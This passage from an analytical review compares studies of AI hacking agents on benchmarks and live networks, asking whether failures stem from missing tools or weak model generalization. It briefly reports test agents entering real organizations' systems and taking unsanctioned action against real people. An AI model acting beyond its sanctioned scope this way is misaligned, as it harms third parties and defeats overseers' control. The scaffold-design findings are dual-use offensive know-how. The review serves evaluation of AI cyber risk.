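Other omissions affect how far the results apply to an ordinary company. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, while AgentCyberRange leaves out Windows domains, cloud accounts and phishing. Some of these gaps make the tests too easy, and others may make them too hard. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He also warned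 that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

### Live systems

AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had entered the systems of real organizations. The AI Security Institute also disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. These incidents show that agents can succeed outside prepared environments, but not how often, because nobody has counted the failed attempts.

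*Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes an authorized experiment by Stanford and the AI security company Gray Swan in which agents and professional penetration testers worked on the same live enterprise network. Agents built for the purpose could outperform most of the professionals at a fraction of the cost. This is good evidence that such agents can succeed on a live network. It doesn't measure their brittleness, which would require comparing their success rates on this network and a tidier version of it.

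## Missing tools or limited generalization

A successful attack on a simulated or live network shows little about how much the agent's model and tools each contributed. Studies that change only the model or only the tools give better evidence of whether failures come from missing tools or limited generalization.

Deng and colleagues tried to count both kinds of failure. They ran five open-source hacking agents, each with four models, on the XBOW web tasks, 13 single machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, and the GOAD network. They then took 200 failed runs, 40 from each agent. Two researchers read the records independently, assigned a cause to each failure and settled their disagreements by discussion.

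| Type | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A (capability gap) | Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B (planning and state) | Forgotten findings | 18% |
| B | Early commitment to one path | 16% |
| B | Too much or too little exploration | 12% |
| B | Completed steps that the agent failed to link | 12% |

Type A failures made up 42 percent of the total and Type B 58 percent, but the balance depended on the length of the attack. XBOW tasks usually take one to three steps, and 68 percent of the failures on them were Type A. On GOAD, where an attack links five to ten steps across several machines, 79 percent were Type B.

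The overall split therefore depends on the mix of tasks. At most about 62 percent of the sampled runs can have come from XBOW, because a larger share would push the Type A total above 42 percent, yet XBOW accounts for 104 of the 122 targets. If runs had been sampled in proportion to the number of targets, Type A would have been the majority.

### Wrong commands and missing documentation

Deng and colleagues assigned these categories from the run records before trying any fixes. A failure was Type A if the agent described a correct approach but lacked the tool for it or used the tool wrongly. It was Type B if the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run but still lost track of what to do.

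This rule could exaggerate the effect of run length. A long run almost always includes some successful tool use, so a late failure is more likely to count as Type B. But an agent that has run a port scan correctly may still lack the documentation for a password-cracking tool.

A wrong command can also result from either missing documentation or a failure to adapt. If an agent uses an option that a tool doesn't have, and it has no manual or useful error message, documentation would probably fix the problem. If the tool prints a list of valid options and the agent repeats its mistake, the agent has failed to adapt to information it already has. Huang, Dave and colleagues saw the second problem in *From Capabilities to Performance*, where their agents kept issuing malformed commands even when corrective feedback was available.

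*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a figure of 19.7 percent for failures caused by tool-calling errors, and treats tool reliability as independent of the model's capability. Deng and colleagues disagree, listing reliable tool use among the things that improve as models do. If they are right, a better model would have fewer Type A failures even with the same tools.

### An 11-point gain and a 15-point gain

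To check that better tools reduce Type A failures, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked. Its success rate on XBOW rose from 27 to 38 percent. They reported this test for only one agent on one benchmark and did not name the model. The initial 27 percent matches PentestGPT's result with GPT-4o, while its results with the other three models ranged from 36 to 42 percent.

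The same agent's score rose 15 points, from 27 to 42 percent, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The documentation raised it by 11 points, apparently from the same starting point. If the results are treated as independent samples, the 95 percent confidence intervals with 104 tasks are about 2 to 28 points for the model and −2 to 24 for the documentation. The four-point difference between the gains is too small to show that either change matters more.

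The new model helped every agent on XBOW, though by different amounts.

| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 15 points |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 12 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 15 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 9 |

The average gain is also about 11 points. Deng and colleagues emphasize that the agents' scores moved closer together, with the gap between the best and worst narrowing from 12 points to 9. They conclude that many features of these agents only compensated for the weaknesses of older models. They report a similar narrowing on the 13 single machines, where the agents took over between seven and eight machines with GPT-5. The exception was Cochise, a specialist in Active Directory, which took over four with either model.

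Adding documentation also fixed fewer failures than the Type A label would suggest. With GPT-4o, PentestGPT failed 73 percent of the XBOW tasks. If 68 percent of those failures were Type A and better tools fixed them all, its score would have risen to about 77 percent. Documentation raised the score to only 38 percent, which means it fixed about 15 percent of the failures. But documentation can't supply a missing program, and the 68 percent is an average over several agents and models.

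Agents did better with a more complete set of tools. Deng and colleagues began with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, with a raw shell and a simple prompt, and added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time.

| Configuration | XBOW | Single machines, out of 13 | GOAD hosts, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

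The tool layer removed about 30 percent of the failures on XBOW, less than half the share that Deng and colleagues attributed to tools. It made no measurable difference on GOAD. This fits their view that longer attacks fail for other reasons, although a small improvement might not show up on a network of only five hosts. They added the planner only after the tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether the planner would have helped as much with a raw shell.

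A plain shell did surprisingly well. With the same model, four older agents scored between 50 and 61 percent on XBOW, and PentestGPT scored 53. Their extra components may have helped with GPT-4o, but a plain shell was roughly as good with GPT-5.2.

### Estimating how hard a path is

Deng and colleagues trace Type B failures to one missing ability: agents cannot judge during a run how difficult a path is. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs 3 steps or 30 may abandon an easy one or waste its budget on a hopeless one. The planner in PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty score for every path:

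$$D = 0.3\,\hat{H} + 0.3\,(1-E) + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,(1-S)$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the model's estimate of the remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open paths. $E$ is the evidence score, $C$ is the share of the context window in use, and $S$ is the path's success rate so far, smoothed so that an untried path starts at 0.5.

In an invented example, an agent has found a password hash and estimates that cracking it will be quick. With $\hat{H}=0.2$, $E=0.8$, $C=0.2$ and $S=0.5$, the difficulty score is 0.26. The planner attacks when the score is below 0.3, so the agent starts cracking. After eight failures, $S$ has fallen to 0.1, the estimate of the remaining steps, $\hat{H}$, has risen to 0.9, and the context window is half full ($C=0.5$). The score is now 0.61, so the planner goes back to gathering information, as it does whenever the score is above 0.6. Between 0.3 and 0.6, it lets the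 model choose. It drops a path whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

Something similar happened on Falafel, a difficult Hack The Box machine. PentestGPT obtained password hashes and failed 47 times to crack them. PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking and used documentation from its knowledge base to find a weakness in how the site compared hashes. The planner changed course, but the documentation supplied the method, so it's unclear from this case whether better planning or better knowledge made the difference.

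Across the 13 machines, PentestGPT v2 changed paths after an average of 5.1 steps, compared with 12.4 for PentestGPT. Deng and colleagues also report that difficulty estimates cut the Type B failure rate from 58 to 27 percent and left the Type A rate unchanged. These rates make sense as shares of the original failures, which would mean the planner turned 31 of every 100 failed runs into successes. They can't be shares of the remaining failures, because those would have to add up to 100 percent.

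The planner asks the model for $\hat{H}$. In a pilot study with GPT-4o, the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the paths fairly well (rank correlation 0.71). GPT-4o evidently could judge difficulty to some extent but didn't do so unless asked, so at least some Type B failures look like tooling gaps in the broad sense.

PentestGPT v2's failure on PlayerTwo, the one machine it did not take over, is closer to a generalization limit. PlayerTwo uses a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service and tried to probe it, but the planner abandoned that path after three failures. Deng and colleagues say their score cannot distinguish a hard problem from a new one. The scaffold may also have contributed to the failure, since three attempts are few for an unknown protocol. With Claude Opus 4.1, the agent did complete 10 of 13 newly released Hack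 The Box machines while their solutions were still secret, so it wasn't simply following published walkthroughs.

### Two models with the same two tools

Bouchari and colleagues changed the model but kept the tools the same. Their simplest agent, the Executor, had only shell commands and Python. It attempted 30 XBOW tasks three times each, with at most 50 steps per attempt. It solved 9 tasks at least once with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, a gain of 33 percentage points (95 percent range roughly 10 to 57). None of the gain came from better tools supplied by the researchers, though GPT-5 may have written scripts that substituted for missing tools.

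Bouchari and colleagues then added two components to the GPT-5 agent. An Evaluator scores the reason for each action before it runs and can send it back for another try. A Planner explores the site first and writes a plan for the others to follow.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, GPT-4.1 | 9 of 30 | – | 36.7 | $1.43 |
| Executor, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 |
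| Executor and Evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 |

With the added components, the agent succeeded more consistently but did not solve more tasks. Its successful runs rose from 45 to 53, out of a maximum of 57 for an agent that solves 19 tasks. Even this improvement is uncertain, since treating the 90 runs as independent gives it a range of about −6 to 23 percentage points.

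Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had only one attempt at each of the 30 tasks because of usage limits. It solved 19, which is more impressive than the same total from the other agents, which had more than one attempt and averaged 15 to 18 successes per round. But Claude Code used a different model, so its result doesn't show that its scaffold was better.

The stronger agents all failed on mostly the same types of task. The types that Bouchari and colleagues discuss include 11 of the 30 tasks, the same number that went unsolved.

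| Type of task | Number | Explanation by Bouchari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting, in which a page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser | 3 | The agents had no browser |
| Command injection and blind database injection | 4 | Long exchanges filled the context and the agents lost track |
| Business logic, meaning flaws in an application's rules | 3 | The agents looked for standard technical flaws instead |
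| Race condition, which depends on the timing of simultaneous requests | 1 | The agents worked one step at a time |

The cross-site scripting failures come from the tooling gap mentioned earlier. The business logic failures fit limited generalization better, because the agents applied familiar methods when they needed to work out what the application was supposed to do. The race condition failure is harder to classify. Bouchari and colleagues blame the sequential design, but the agents could have used a Python script to send several requests at once. Claude Code could also have started several agents in parallel but did not infer that it needed to.

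Their explanation of the injection failures fits poorly with another of their results. The Planner identified the vulnerability in 23 tasks, but the agent failed to exploit four of them, including all three cross-site scripting tasks. If the unsolved tasks are the 11 in the table, the Planner missed the flaw in at least three of the four injection tasks, and a context that fills up during a long exploit can't explain why.

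It can also be hard to judge from the record of a run why an agent failed. In one failed run, a missing tool may have caused what looks like poor planning. The task was cross-site scripting, and the Executor found a way around an input filter by step 31, but the agent had no browser in which to use it. The Executor spent the remaining steps searching image files and other static files for the flag, which Bouchari and colleagues describe as a loss of focus.

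Bouchari and colleagues conclude that the common ceiling of 19 tasks suggests fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. The evidence for this is weak, since the ceiling includes at least three tasks that need a browser and comes from two model families of about the same generation. The ceiling had also moved a long way with the previous change of model, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

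### When a scaffold holds the model back

Scaffolds can still make a large difference when the model stays the same. Peng and colleagues ran 13 hacking agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 22 XBOW tasks, two attempts each, and gave more points for harder tasks. The agents scored between 18 and 88 out of 130 points. The spread was far wider than Deng and colleagues found among their five agents, though the two studies selected and scored agents differently.

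Two plain agents, built on Kimi CLI and Claude Code with simple prompts, scored 72 and 69, higher than nine of the 13 specialized agents. The design of some specialized agents hindered them. For example, H-Pentest had three planners whose advice could conflict, and CHYing had a separate agent for security tools that it rarely called. CTFSolver, the best of the 13, also used several agents, but it had them explore different paths in parallel and stopped them all when one succeeded.

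A new scaffold may therefore score higher because it removes an obstacle that the old one created. PentestGPT scored only 18 points in this comparison, so an improvement over it could come more from avoiding PentestGPT's problems than from supplying something a plain agent lacks.

### Five additions with suspiciously exact gains

Huang and colleagues seem to provide the most detailed measurements of improved scaffolds. They added five functions, one at a time, to three agents built on GPT-4 and measured the share of subtasks completed on practice machines.

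| Addition | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory of earlier results | +12.3 points | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messages between the agent's modules | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks that suppress needless tool use | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Plans that change after failures | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring of live network events | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

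The largest reported gain came from planning for two agents and from communication between modules for PentestGPT. However, each agent's baseline and five gains add up to exactly 100 percent. Separate measurements would almost never produce that total for all three agents, because several additions should fix some of the same failed subtasks. The figures look more like a division of the remaining failures among five causes than like independent results, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the totals.

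The baselines are also puzzling. When GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are used as plain assistants, their overall completion rates match the simple averages of their results in seven task categories. For the three specialized agents, the same averages are about 46, 69 and 73 percent, far above the stated baselines of 25.9, 41.2 and 52.1 percent. The gains are therefore poor evidence of how much any addition would help.

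All six systems failed at every man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker intercepts traffic between two machines. They failed partly because they received only text descriptions of the network and could not react to events in time. Huang and colleagues report that monitoring helped with this. But the models also misread plain-text logins in captured traffic and chose attacks that didn't suit the target, and faster access to the network would not correct these errors.

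### Planning failures in newer models

Deng and colleagues say the cause of Type B failures hardly depends on the model. Their failure counts can't establish this, because the counts aren't broken down by model and cover only failed runs. One type of failure can keep the same share of all failures while becoming rarer. For example, an old model might fail 80 of 100 runs, with 46 failures involving planning, while a new model fails 20 of 100, with 12 involving planning. The share is close to 60 percent for both, but the new model has about three-quarters fewer planning failures.

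Results on long attacks suggest such a fall. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 got much further than GPT-4o with the same token limit and a simple scaffold, and later models completed the range. The later runs may have used a different scaffold, so they are weaker evidence about the models alone. Still, agents without PentestGPT v2's planner made large gains on the kind of task where Deng and colleagues expected difficulty with planning to limit them.

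Planning failures still occur, though. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman et al., 2026) compared an old version of PentestGPT running Kimi K2.5 with a newer autonomous version running Claude Opus 4.8. In the old version, a person typed in the agent's commands and returned the output without giving advice.

Both agents took over Metasploitable 2 every time. On two harder practice machines, Bob and Tr0ll, the old agent failed in all three trials after completing 7 to 9 of 14 subtasks, while the new one succeeded in all six of its trials. Lovelace and colleagues changed the model, scaffold, memory and degree of autonomy together, so they don't attribute the improvement to any particular change.

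The old agent failed mostly because it used the information it had poorly. In one trial on Tr0ll, it found a file whose name was the password but tried the file's contents instead, then guessed passwords for about ten rounds. In the other trial, it mistook part of a web address for a location in a program's memory and was still examining the program when the trial ended.

Lovelace and colleagues also gave both versions a record of what they had already explored, but this did not make either more successful. The new agent already succeeded every time and had never repeated an exploration task with the same objective, so there was no forgetting to prevent. The old agent was tested with the record only on Metasploitable 2, where its average reasoning time per round rose from 99 to 287 seconds. With an early version of the record, the part of the new agent that carries out tasks kept consulting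 it, which in one run left the agent one step short of root access.

The new scaffold failed in all three runs with Claude Opus 5 on a longer target, a Hack The Box machine called Enigma. The agent chose 56 to 59 tasks in each run, nearly all of them to list or test parts of the target. The final records of two runs contain no exploitation tasks, and the four in the third run's record gained no access. The agent kept dividing its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions. It wasn't forgetting earlier work, since it never repeated a task with the same objective.

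Opus 5 is a recent model, so this is a serious counterexample to the idea that only old models have planning problems. But the scaffold may have encouraged the behaviour. Its planning module receives only part of the run's history and can propose just one new task at a time. The scaffold's maintainers had also reported the same pattern on Enigma. Running Opus 5 in a plain shell would show whether the model or the scaffold was responsible.

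### The cells that remain empty

A two-by-two experiment would test an older and a newer model, each with basic and improved tools. The existing studies cover different parts of this design.

| Study | Older or weaker model, basic tools | Same model, improved tools | Newer or stronger model, basic tools | Same model, improved tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, PentestGPT documentation on XBOW | 27% | 38% | 42% | Not measured |
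| Deng and colleagues, tool layer on XBOW | Not measured | Not measured | 54% | 68% |
| Bouchari and colleagues, Planner and Evaluator | 9 of 30 tasks | Not measured | 19 of 30 tasks | 19 of 30 tasks |
| Lovelace and colleagues, Bob and Tr0ll | 0 of 3 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 6 of 6 runs |

The first row assumes that the documentation test used GPT-4o. Its empty cell is for GPT-5 with the same documentation, and that result would matter more than either gain alone. The score should stay near 42 percent if GPT-5 already knows what the documentation contains, and reach about 53 percent if the two gains are independent. A score above that would mean that GPT-5 uses the documentation better than GPT-4o does.

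If $s$ is the success rate in each cell, the difference between the two tool gains is

$$I = (s_{\text{new, improved}} - s_{\text{new, basic}}) - (s_{\text{old, improved}} - s_{\text{old, basic}})$$

For the three outcomes just described, $I$ would be about −11, 0 and above 0, respectively. Running each XBOW task once would not be enough to tell them apart, because with success rates near 40 percent the 95 percent margin of error on $I$ is about 19 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 1,500 independent runs per cell, or about 14 attempts at each task.

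In a related comparison, Deng and colleagues tested all four combinations of two agents, PentestGPT and PentestGPT v2, and two modes of GPT-5.2, with and without thinking. On XBOW, thinking raised PentestGPT from 45 to 53 percent and PentestGPT v2 from 76 to 85, so the gains were almost independent and $I$ was only 1 point. Changing the agent added more than 30 points in either mode. But PentestGPT v2 also has a different planner and memory, not just different tools, and thinking mode is a setting of the same model rather than a newer model.

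Mai and colleagues also tested two agents with two models, and both agents solved fewer CTF tasks with GPT-5 than with DeepSeek-V3. The agents differed in so many ways that this comparison can't isolate the effect of tools either.

A better experiment would use the same plain scaffold throughout. The basic version would have a shell and Python. The improved version would add persistent sessions, a browser, full output and documentation that explains the tools but not methods of attack. Testers would give every condition the same budget and also run each model with a larger one, because improved tools may only save turns.

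A test of brittleness would also need both $p$ and $q$ in every cell. The Evolve-CTF experiment gives both rates for several models, but with only one set of tools, so the half of the design with improved tools is still missing.
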